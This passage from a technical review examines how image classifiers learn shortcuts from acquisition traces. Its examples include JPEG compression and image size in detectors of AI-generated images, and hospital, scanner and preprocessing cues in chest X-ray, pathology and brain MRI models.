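The paper suggests that the generator learned which traces usually accompany which subjects in its training photographs and reproduced those pairings. For example, if its training photographs of owls were noisier than those of kitchens, its generated images of owls would be noisier too, and a network trained on the generated images could learn the same shortcut.

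Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) found direct evidence that generators can copy compression traces. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, they studied diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise. They averaged a measure of repeating patterns over the noise residuals of 1,000 pictures from each source. Two models trained on bedroom photographs, all JPEGs of quality 75, produced pictures with the same 8 × 8 grid as the photographs, although the models never applied JPEG compression. Models of the same two types trained on ImageNet, where the grid is barely visible on average, did not reproduce it.

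Finding no grid in the ImageNet models doesn't rule out the explanation for Stable Diffusion, because averaging over all subjects can hide traces that occur only with some of them. Generators also leave their own patterns. Corvi and colleagues found one that repeats every four or eight pixels, depending on how much the model enlarges its internal representation to produce the final picture. But a generator leaves this pattern on all its pictures, so it can't help a network tell their subjects apart.

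The sensitivity could also have a simpler cause. All the generated pictures had the same compression, so the network never had to learn that pictures of owls can have different JPEG settings. It may have kept low-level detail because fur and feathers require it, and responded to compression as a side effect. To decide between the explanations, one could measure the noise residuals of the generated pictures in each class and check whether they differ between classes in the same way as those of real photographs.

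## Detectors of AI-generated images that learn file format

Detectors of AI-generated images are trained on real photographs, which mostly come from websites that store them as JPEGs, and on generated images, which researchers tend to save as lossless PNGs. A network trained on these files unchanged can score well by recognising JPEG compression while learning little about generators.

Detectors trained on GenImage, a benchmark of more than a million images, can learn to separate real from generated images by file format and size. The real photographs come from ImageNet, and most are JPEGs of quality 96. The generated images are PNGs from eight generators, each with a fixed output size: 128 × 128 pixels for BigGAN, 256 × 256 for three others, 512 × 512 for Wukong and two versions of Stable Diffusion, and 1,024 × 1,024 for Midjourney. The photographs vary in size, but most are 450 to 550 pixels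 on a side.

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) compared six widely used datasets, including GenImage. The generated images were PNGs in all six, while the real photographs were JPEGs in five. In the sixth, most of the real photographs had been JPEGs before someone saved them as PNGs, so the file extensions match but the pixels still differ. Earlier papers had noted that such differences can mislead a detector. Grommelt and colleagues used GenImage to test whether detectors rely on them.

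### Two recompression tests

They trained a separate ResNet50 on each generator's subset of GenImage, together with about as many ImageNet photographs. Each network was nearly perfect on new pictures from its own generator. They then compressed the generated test pictures as JPEGs. Averaged over all pairs of training and test generators, accuracy fell to 53.9% at quality 95 and 50.6% at quality 80, where guessing gives 50%. Almost all the errors were generated pictures classified as photographs. At quality 95, the BigGAN detector misclassified every generated picture.

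This result may mean that the networks learned to treat compressed pictures as real. But compression also removes fine detail, where generators leave many of their traces, so a detector that relied on those traces could fail in the same way.

The second test used FFHQ, a collection of real face photographs stored as PNGs. These pictures contain no generator traces for compression to erase. The Midjourney detector correctly called them real at these rates:

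| Uncompressed | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Quality 80 | Quality 70 | Quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.45% | 94.84% | 98.93% | 99.95% | 99.99% | 100% |

The detector misclassified about one in five uncompressed photographs as generated, and compressing the photographs corrected all of these errors. The network had shrunk each photograph from 1,024 to 224 pixels, which left each JPEG block less than two pixels wide. It must therefore have responded to some effect of compression other than the block grid, perhaps the loss of fine detail.

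The FFHQ photographs came from Flickr and had already been cropped and resized, so compression may also have hidden resizing traces that the detector had treated as signs of a generated image. Either way, how the detector classified a real photograph depended on how the file was saved.

### Image size as a second cue

ResNet50 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. Resizing to fit cuts the width of a typical ImageNet photograph by half, but cuts the width of a 256-pixel image from a generator such as GLIDE by only an eighth. The network can therefore use traces of heavy shrinking as a sign that an image is real.

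Grommelt and colleagues tested this with real photographs of different sizes. They first retrained the detectors on pictures with matched compression, because the original detectors recognised nearly every photograph by its JPEG traces. The retrained detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated pictures they were trained on. The BigGAN detector, for example, was usually right unless one side of the photograph measured between 100 and 150 pixels. The Midjourney detector did worse on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, but Stable Diffusion's pictures are about as large as most ImageNet photographs, so there were few photographs of clearly different size to compare.

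### Training on matched files

To remove the compression cue, the researchers kept only photographs of quality 96 and compressed the generated pictures once at the same quality. Average accuracy rose from 53.9% to 67.2% at a test quality of 95. The gain shrank to 4.5 percentage points at quality 60, presumably because such heavy compression also destroys genuine evidence.

A common precaution is to randomly compress all training pictures. This makes the photographs and generated pictures more alike but leaves a difference between them, because the photographs end up compressed twice and the generated pictures only once.

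For the three generators with 512-pixel pictures, the researchers also matched size. They chose photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side, cropped all pictures to 450 pixels before shrinking them, and balanced the subjects. Although this left about 75,000 of 320,000 training pictures, accuracy averaged over all test generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer.

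These gains combine several changes. Matching compression alone had improved accuracy on other generators only slightly, so most of the gain probably came from matching size or from the new cropping. The test sets also differed. The researchers compressed the PNG files before testing the new detectors, but tested the old ones on the original files, where the format still distinguished real images from generated ones. The comparison therefore probably favoured the old detectors.

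Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion scored about seven points lower on Wukong images, which are the same size as Stable Diffusion's. Their earlier success on Wukong evidently depended partly on image size.

It is odd that matching compression helped with other generators, because every GenImage subset has the same difference in format, and a detector that relied on it should have transferred well. Grommelt and colleagues offer two explanations. Without the format cue, the network may have had to learn traces that more generators share. Alternatively, since diffusion models can reproduce compression traces from their training photographs, the original detectors may have learned to tell real compression from one generator's reproduction of it, which would not help with another generator.

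### Testing with matched formats

A detector's AUROC can depend heavily on which real photographs are used to test it. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024), Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues tested published detectors on pictures from many generators, paired with photographs from six collections. One detector, DIRE, reconstructs each picture with a diffusion model and examines what has changed. Its AUROC was at least 0.997 with photographs from COCO, ImageNet or LAION, which contain JPEGs, but only 0.397 with FFHQ and 0.455 with RAISE, whose photographs are uncompressed.

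The mix of generators varied between collections, but the contrast also appears for single generators. On DALL·E 3 images, DIRE scored 0.999 with COCO photographs and 0.476 with RAISE photographs. A detector based on noise patterns dropped from 0.995 to 0.002, so it still separated the two classes almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed.

Compression can't explain everything, because DIRE scored only 0.534 with photographs from LSUN, which are also JPEGs. Cozzolino and colleagues proposed a detector that learns only from real photographs. It measures how well a compression model trained on them predicts a picture's pixels, and its best version averaged between 0.86 and 0.92 on all six collections.

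File format can also make detectors that need no training look better or worse. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) audited methods that calculate a score with an existing network. One method passes a picture through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds it, and measures how much the picture changes. Generated pictures usually change less. On 1,500 GenImage pictures, the AUROC of one version of this method rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.762 after heavy file compression, so compression appeared to make detection easier.

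The researchers then saved all pictures at quality 95 before the heavier compression. The rise in AUROC shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, and most of what remained came from BigGAN. Both rises are small for this many pictures, since a single AUROC here has a standard error of about 0.013. Comparing AUROCs on the same pictures reduces the uncertainty in the difference, however.

When images were not heavily compressed, matching formats changed the scores by at most about 0.01, while replacing the network that measures the difference between pictures changed them by 0.085. Format therefore had little effect on this method's overall score, but it distorted the conclusion about robustness.

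Pictures saved with the same settings can still have different compression histories. In this audit, the ImageNet photographs were already JPEGs, so saving every picture at quality 95 compressed the photographs a second time and the generated pictures only once. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) likewise describes a test set in which every file has byte-identical quantisation tables. This makes the headers useless as a cue, but a second compression can still leave gaps in the coefficient histograms of photographs that started out as JPEGs. Selecting photographs by JPEG quality and compressing the generated pictures once, as Grommelt and colleagues did, matches the histories more closely, and starting from raw photographs is better still.

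JPEG compression settings can reveal an image's class even when every file in a dataset is a JPEG. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) evaluated an ensemble that combines five scores from three detectors. Their main test set had 1,000 faces from FFHQ and 1,000 generated by StyleGAN, all JPEGs of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. After a reviewer asked about compression, they checked 250 files from each class. The real faces all had the same quantisation table, and the generated faces all had another, with steps about a quarter as large, so these files could be sorted by class from their headers alone.

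The best single detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on the faces, and the ensemble had 0.990. On a second test set of 80 screenshots, they scored 0.456 and 0.411, neither distinguishable from guessing. Taking a screenshot rescales the picture and saves it as a new file, so the detectors may have lost a compression cue. But the screenshots also showed different subjects and came from different generators, which could also explain the drop. Saving all the faces with one quantisation table and testing again would help separate these explanations, but Singh and colleagues did not do this.

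### Evidence or shortcut

Unlike a blight detector, which should ignore every acquisition trace, a detector of generated images has to rely on faint patterns of the same kind, because a good generated picture may otherwise look exactly like a photograph. A trace is evidence rather than a shortcut if it would still separate generated images from photographs after both had passed through the same pipeline.

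Let T be a trace and H the processing that a picture undergoes after a camera or generator has produced it. T is evidence of origin if, for some processing h,

P(T | camera, H = h) ≠ P(T | generator, H = h)

If the two sides are equal for every h, T is a shortcut, because it can predict the label only through differences in how photographs and generated pictures were processed.

JPEG traces from storage fail this test because saving both classes in the same way removes the difference between them. The repeating pattern that diffusion models leave in their images passes because it remains after both classes undergo the same mild compression. Demosaicing patterns and PRNU also pass, provided the pipeline starts after the camera has produced the image.

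A detector can legitimately use a generator's imitation of the JPEG grid, since the generator produces it. But the imitation depends on the photographs the generator was trained on, and could disappear in the generator's next version.

The shared pipeline has to be mild, because very strong compression can erase genuine evidence and make it look like a shortcut. A trace that passes the test is not necessarily widely useful. For example, some companies add invisible watermarks to their generators' output, but these would not help detect images from other generators. Differences in subject also pass the test, because saving a file differently does not change what it shows, so a fair comparison also needs matched content.

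### Measuring which way compression pushes a detector

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, use a similar distinction between bias and lack of robustness. They compress images and measure how much the detector's score changes on a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). If compression only hides the evidence, they expect the scores of both classes to move towards 0.5. For example, photographs might rise from 0.1 to 0.3 while generated images fall from 0.9 to 0.7, so the two average shifts add up to zero. If the detector uses compression itself as a sign of one class, both scores move in the same direction. Their sensitivity measure is the absolute value of the sum of the two average shifts at each compression level, averaged over all levels. It ranges from 0 to 2.

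To test the measure, they trained three versions of a CLIP-based detector on the same 800 photographs and 800 generated pictures. Only the compression differed:

| Compression in training | Average shift, real | Average shift, generated | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Quality 80, real only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Quality 80, generated only | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

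Reversing the pairing of compression and class also reversed the direction of the shifts. The loss of generator traces cannot explain this, because losing them would not make a real photograph look generated. An ordinary robustness test compresses both classes equally and reports accuracy. It gave similar results for the two biased detectors, although they made opposite mistakes.

The measure can give false positives. If a detector looks for generator traces and calls everything else real, compression would change its scores only on generated images, and the sensitivity would be high even if the training data were perfectly matched. The shift on uncompressed photographs is clearer evidence of a format shortcut, for the same reason as in the FFHQ test.

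By this standard, AIDE, one of six published detectors in the study, is strongly biased. Compression lowered its average score for real photographs by 0.55, so the average for uncompressed ones must have been above 0.5, on the generated side. Compression also improved its accuracy on this test set, because so many real photographs moved to the correct side. AIDE's overall sensitivity was 1.074, compared with 0.15 to 0.28 for four of the others. Three of the five scores in Singh and colleagues' ensemble come from versions of AIDE, and the real faces in their test set were more heavily compressed than the generated ones. A bias like this would have raised those scores.

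### Generated pictures made from the photographs themselves

The sixth detector, B-Free, had a sensitivity of only 0.075. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, trained it on real photographs and versions of them generated with Stable Diffusion. Each photograph and its generated version show nearly the same thing, so the network cannot use the subject to tell them apart. Guillaro and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier detectors and better-calibrated scores across 27 generators.

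Ricker and colleagues found B-Free more sensitive to compression on a second pair of datasets than on the first, and shrinking and rotation also shifted its scores. Each of the six detectors was affected by at least one of the changes they tried. Still, B-Free's low sensitivity to JPEG, measured by researchers who did not develop it, is useful evidence for matched training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of matching, because B-Free also differs from the other detectors in its training augmentations.

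Other matched training sets pair photographs with copies run through a generator's autoencoder, which changes the content very little and keeps the size. According to *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a detector trained on generated pictures from only one autoencoder learns only that autoencoder's traces and may miss those of other generators. These traces are legitimate evidence by the pipeline test, but too narrow. The paper therefore combines generated pictures from several sources, all made from the same photographs.

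### Do compression-sensitive encoders make better detectors?

Sensitivity to low-level traces might help in detecting generated images. Stojnić and colleagues tested this with the ResNet50 networks they had trained on ImageNet with artificial links between compression and class. They used each frozen network as an encoder and gave every test picture the label of its nearest neighbour, real or generated. According to the paper, the networks trained with strong links, which were sensitive to compression, detected generated pictures noticeably better.

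The improvements were modest, and none of these networks would make a usable detector. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% over 19 test sets, where guessing gives 50%. On pictures from ProGAN, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 71.4% when half of the training pictures had their class's compression setting. On pictures from a guided diffusion model, it fell from 51.2% to 49.9% with this partial link but rose to 55.0% with a complete one. On DALL·E pictures, it hardly changed.

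Stojnić and colleagues attribute the improvement to the encoder's general attention to fine detail, which would help it detect traces left by image generators. But they followed an earlier evaluation by Ojha and colleagues, whose dataset pairs JPEG photographs with PNG generated images and is one of the six that Grommelt and colleagues examined. If the new evaluation kept those formats, an encoder sensitive to compression could score better simply by recognising the file format. Repeating the test with matched files would show how much of the improvement remains.

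### The same problem in speech

Voice anti-spoofing systems decide whether a recording contains a live speaker or an imitation, such as synthetic speech. *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) studies how biases in training and test recordings affect these systems' scores, without access to their inner workings. An experimenter can introduce a bias by, for example, applying MP3 compression to only one class. A classifier trained on such recordings can be almost perfect when the test recordings have the same bias, but can do worse than chance when the bias is reversed.

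## Hospital and scanner traces in medical images

A developer of AI-image detectors can save real and generated pictures in the same way, so that file format no longer predicts the label. It is harder to separate a medical image's origin from the patient it shows, because each hospital has its own scanners and protocols and serves a population with its own disease rates. A model that recognises the hospital therefore learns real information about the patient's risk, along with irrelevant details of the equipment.

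The same problem exists inside a hospital, because staff bring a portable X-ray machine to patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. The type of machine is therefore linked to the severity of the illness. MIMIC-CXR, a widely used collection of chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, comes largely from intensive and emergency care. According to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, 60.5% of the collection's frontal images were taken with portable machines.

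### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, but its labels were also looser, because the software that read its radiology reports counted any mention of possible pneumonia as a case.

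Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test set. Overall, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without. Because a ranking by hospital has only two values, its AUROC is the average of these two shares, or about 0.86.

A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on NIH's. Networks trained on a single hospital did about as well on that hospital's X-rays (0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for NIH). Pooling had therefore mainly helped the network rank X-rays from different hospitals against each other, and had not noticeably improved its ability to find pneumonia within either hospital.

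To test this directly, Zech and colleagues selected five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, and only its distribution between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
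| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the rates differed, the better the networks did on the hospitals they had trained on. Performance in Indiana appears to have dropped, but this is less certain because the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia. The confidence interval for the lowest Indiana score, 0.552 to 0.730, overlaps the interval for the balanced set, 0.645 to 0.819.

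Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, even though the images were reduced to 224 × 224 pixels. The metal markers that technicians place on patients to distinguish left from right differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

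The problem remains when a model is trained and used in a single hospital. A network also distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and had a pneumonia rate of 41.1%, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines and had a rate of 32.8%. The Fujifilm images were also stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards.

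### COVID-19 datasets

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. This linked source and diagnosis perfectly, as phone and manufacturer were linked in the Disjoint set of bottle photographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Networks trained on it did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain.

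The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, where both classes came from the same region. These networks also did well on images from their own sources and poorly on the other dataset. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, so the sources were not comparable even though they shared a region.

DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays to identify the cues. Swapping the left–right marker between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, which imitated the positioning in the positive images, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. These cues are visible, unlike most pipeline traces. But *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast also predicted the diagnosis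 in COVIDx, an open COVID-19 dataset. It found neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals, though these could still contain other cues, such as markers.

The positive and negative images from Valencia also had these differences in positioning. A network could therefore use the same shortcut there, and some of its remaining performance on the external test may not have come from signs of disease.

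### Neighbours of a pathology slide

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and scanned at high magnification. Staining procedures and scanners differ between medical centres. *Biased data, biased AI* suggests that networks could recognise one institution's slides by their purplish stain or by noise patterns that are easiest to see in the empty background.

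Developers now build many pathology tools on encoders pretrained on large collections of slides. To measure whether centre or disease has more influence on the resulting representations, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the Robustness Index. For each small image, or patch, they find the k patches with the most similar representations and count how many share its cancer type and how many share its centre:

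R = Σ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

Here y is the cancer type, c is the centre, i runs over all patches and j over the k nearest neighbours of each. The function 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value above 1 means that neighbours share the cancer type more often than they share the centre.

Suppose a breast cancer patch from centre A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| | Centre A | Other centres |
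|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 2 |
| Other cancers | 3 | 1 |

Six neighbours share its cancer type and seven share its centre, so this patch alone would give an index of 6/7, or 0.86.

de Jong and colleagues computed the index with k = 50 for ten encoders, using 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Its predecessor Virchow and UNI2-h both scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A newer version was therefore not always more robust. Simple classifiers trained on the representations also recovered the centre more accurately than the cancer type:

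| Encoder | Robustness Index | Accuracy, cancer type | Accuracy, centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |

The two Phikon encoders were the least robust of the four but the best at predicting cancer type. They may preserve more information of every kind. Not every centre in this collection supplied every cancer type, so some of their accuracy may also have come from recognising the centre.

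The researchers also tested whether the centre causes mistakes by examining the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier. If the classifier mistakes a breast cancer patch from centre A for colon cancer, colon cancer patches must have outvoted breast cancer patches among its nearest neighbours. All five centres had supplied both cancers in equal numbers, so about a fifth of these misleading colon patches would come from centre A if the centre had no influence. The share was higher for every encoder. With Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours of the wrong class came from the same centre as the misclassified patch in more than 95% of cases. The centre evidently affects which mistakes the classifier makes, but this analysis does not measure how many mistakes would disappear without that influence.

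Individual slides from a single centre can also carry identifiable traces. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, tested seven encoders on nine prostate slides from nine patients at the same institution. Classifiers identified which slide a patch came from in 81% to 90% of cases, compared with 11% for guessing. The differences between slides could reflect the patients' tissue as well as staining. HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, made slides easiest to identify but also graded tissue from new slides most accurately, at 59.7%.

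### PathoROB and distance-based scores

The original index can understate the centre's influence because neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre, like four in the example, count in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1. In the 2,000-patch collection, each combination of cancer type and centre had 100 patches. If an encoder grouped patches perfectly by combination, all 50 neighbours counted for each patch could match it on both. The index would then be exactly 1, even though the centre strongly influenced the encoder's representations.

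PathoROB, a later benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, leaves these neighbours out. It counts only neighbours that share the biological class but come from another centre, and neighbours that share the centre but belong to another class. The score is the fraction that are of the first kind, from 0 to 1. In the example, two are of the first kind and three of the second, so the score is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), the benchmark contains 28 biological classes from 34 centres in three datasets. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 encoders in the original evaluation scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Fine-tuning can raise such scores, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports an improvement for every encoder it tested.

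Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, criticise this version of the index as well. The index counts neighbours but ignores their distance, and it produces one score for the whole collection, which can hide a badly affected group of patches. It also excludes every patch whose neighbours each share both its class and its centre, or neither.

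These exclusions are extensive on Camelyon, a collection of 20,400 patches of tumour and normal tissue. The score used 11 neighbours, but the first neighbour that would count typically ranked about 149th. Only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the score, depending on the encoder, so two encoders can receive scores based on largely different patches.

Grisi and colleagues propose a margin called CRoMa, which searches as far out as necessary. For a tumour patch from centre A, it finds the five nearest tumour patches from other centres and the five nearest normal patches from centre A, and compares their average distances. The margin lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the tumour patches are closer. Every patch receives a margin, so one can also calculate the share of patches for which the centre outweighs the biology. These are the results for six of the 20 pathology encoders on Camelyon:

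| Encoder | Fixed-neighbour score | Patches contributing to it | Median margin | Patches with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 31.4% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.662 | 35.9% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 0.515 | 13.0% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 0.108 | 9.6% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 16.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 0.013 | 12.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% |

The criticism matters less for ranking encoders than for finding vulnerable patches. The two measures rank the encoders almost identically (rank correlation 0.95), and so would a simple test of how accurately the centre can be recovered (−0.94, negative because easier recovery goes with lower margins). But although Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, the centre outweighs the biology for almost twice as many patches with CONCH. A hospital choosing between them would want to know which patches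 those are.

The scores also depend on the dataset. Seven of the 20 encoders had a negative median score on Camelyon, one did on a second dataset, and none did on a third. Midnight-12k ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on the other two. One of those two is part of TCGA, the public archive that supplied all of Midnight-12k's training slides.

Training on pathology slides does not necessarily make an encoder more robust to differences between centres. DINOv2-B, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, had a higher median margin on Camelyon than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, though it was worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

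### Race and the way an X-ray is taken

Hospital traces can also be linked to patient demographics. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally can't recognise from an image. AUROCs for X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, including on data from other hospitals. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. A ninth of the image was usually enough to predict race.

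The researchers thought the networks were unlikely to rely on local imaging practices. Performance stayed high when they used images from one type of equipment or one hospital, and they argued that all patients in two of the datasets were imaged in the same places and by the same processes. One of these datasets, MIMIC-CXR, mixes portable and standard X-rays. If patients of different races are sent for portable X-rays at different rates, the type of X-ray predicts race even within one hospital. Stanford's *Hidden Racial Variables* adds that staff in two imaging rooms may have learned to position patients differently, even if the equipment is the same.

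Lotter examined such factors in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites it as evidence that technical parameters such as the view contribute strongly to race recognition. Lotter also found that mitigating these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as wrongly declaring a patient healthy, and the bias is a difference between groups in how often this happens.

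The view could cause this bias even if the model does not use race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misses 10% of sick patients on portable X-rays and 30% on standard ones. If 80% of the sick patients in one group have portable X-rays, the model misses 14% of that group. If only 40% do in another group, it misses 22%. Choosing a separate decision threshold for each view, so that the model misses 20% on both, would give both groups the same rate.

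Lotter's result doesn't refute Gichoya and colleagues, because acquisition can contribute to race recognition without fully explaining it. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether the distribution of grey levels carries information about race without any anatomy. According to Sutariya and Petersen, it does. But exposure and image processing affect grey levels as much as body tissue does, so this result fits either explanation.

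Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease on frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, then froze it and trained a classifier to predict race from its representation. They compared the original images with versions that were masked outside the lungs, cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, or processed to even out local contrast (CLAHE). For the external test, they used CheXpert, a collection from another hospital.

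| Preprocessing | Race AUROC, internal | Race AUROC, external | Diagnosis AUROC, internal | Diagnosis AUROC, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

The race scores are far below those of Gichoya and colleagues, but the two sets are not comparable because this network had learned to recognise disease, not race. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it lowered the external race score with hardly any loss in diagnostic performance, but it did not lower the internal score. The representation may therefore contain as much information about race as it did without cropping, in a form that transfers less well to another hospital.

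### A cue created by preprocessing

Masking can also add information, because the edge of the mask becomes part of the network's input. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in brain scans. Before analysing such scans, researchers commonly use software to remove the skull and other surrounding tissue, leaving the brain on a black background with a sharp outline.

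The study used 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. The researchers trained the same type of network on complete and skull-stripped scans. They also made black-and-white versions, in which every point brighter than a threshold became white, to remove the contrast between types of brain tissue. The threshold was a percentage of the typical brightness of white matter. Average accuracies were:

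| Version | Complete head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey levels | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

At the lowest threshold, a skull-stripped scan is little more than a silhouette of the brain, yet accuracy was only 3.5 points lower than with all grey levels. Maps of the regions that influenced the networks also highlighted the edge of the brain. Skull-stripping had evidently made the brain's outline easy for the networks to use.

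Tinauer and colleagues call this a shortcut because the networks relied on shape instead of finer changes in the tissue. But Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline is evidence of the disease, unlike a scanner trace. The experiment shows that preprocessing can change which cue a network uses. To show that the cue is a shortcut in the stricter sense, researchers would have to change its link with the disease, for example by testing on healthy people with small brains or using different skull-stripping software.

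### When the hospital is useful information

A doctor might object that a model should take the hospital into account. The same shadow on an X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia in a ward full of pneumonia patients than in a routine check-up. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds after the X-ray = odds before the X-ray × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the shadow is among people with pneumonia than among those without it. Suppose the ratio is 5. At Mount Sinai's recorded rate of 34.2%, the probability of pneumonia rises to 72%. At NIH's rate of 1.2%, it rises to only 6%. A model that gave both patients the same probability would be wrong about at least one of them.

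The objection is correct about the probabilities, but it does not justify letting the network infer the hospital from the pixels. Developers can supply the local disease rate as a separate number and update it when it changes. A network that has learned to associate a Konica Minolta image with a high rate will keep doing so after the emergency department buys the same machine. A doctor who already knows that the patient is on a high-risk ward may also count that risk twice, in their own judgement and in the model's score.

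In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, MIT researchers recommend that hospitals train models on their own data when they have enough. This keeps the overall disease rate realistic, but equipment and risk can also be linked within one hospital, as in Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department.

Some shortcuts work in almost every hospital but still make a model less useful. Zech and colleagues point out that because doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could pass tests at many hospitals but miss the collapse in emergency patients who have not been treated yet.

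## Auditing a dataset for links between origin and label

Zech, DeGrave and their colleagues knew which hospital or collection each X-ray came from. People who inherit a dataset often know less, because the records may be missing or may list a hospital but not the machine. Forensic measurements could fill this gap and let a developer look for links between origin and label before training a model. The argument for such an audit has four premises:

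1. Forensic tools can measure the traces that models exploit.
2. These measurements can sort images by source accurately enough.
3. An association between source and label signals a risk that a model will learn a shortcut.
4. An intervention, such as changing the trace or its pairing with the label, can confirm that a model uses it.

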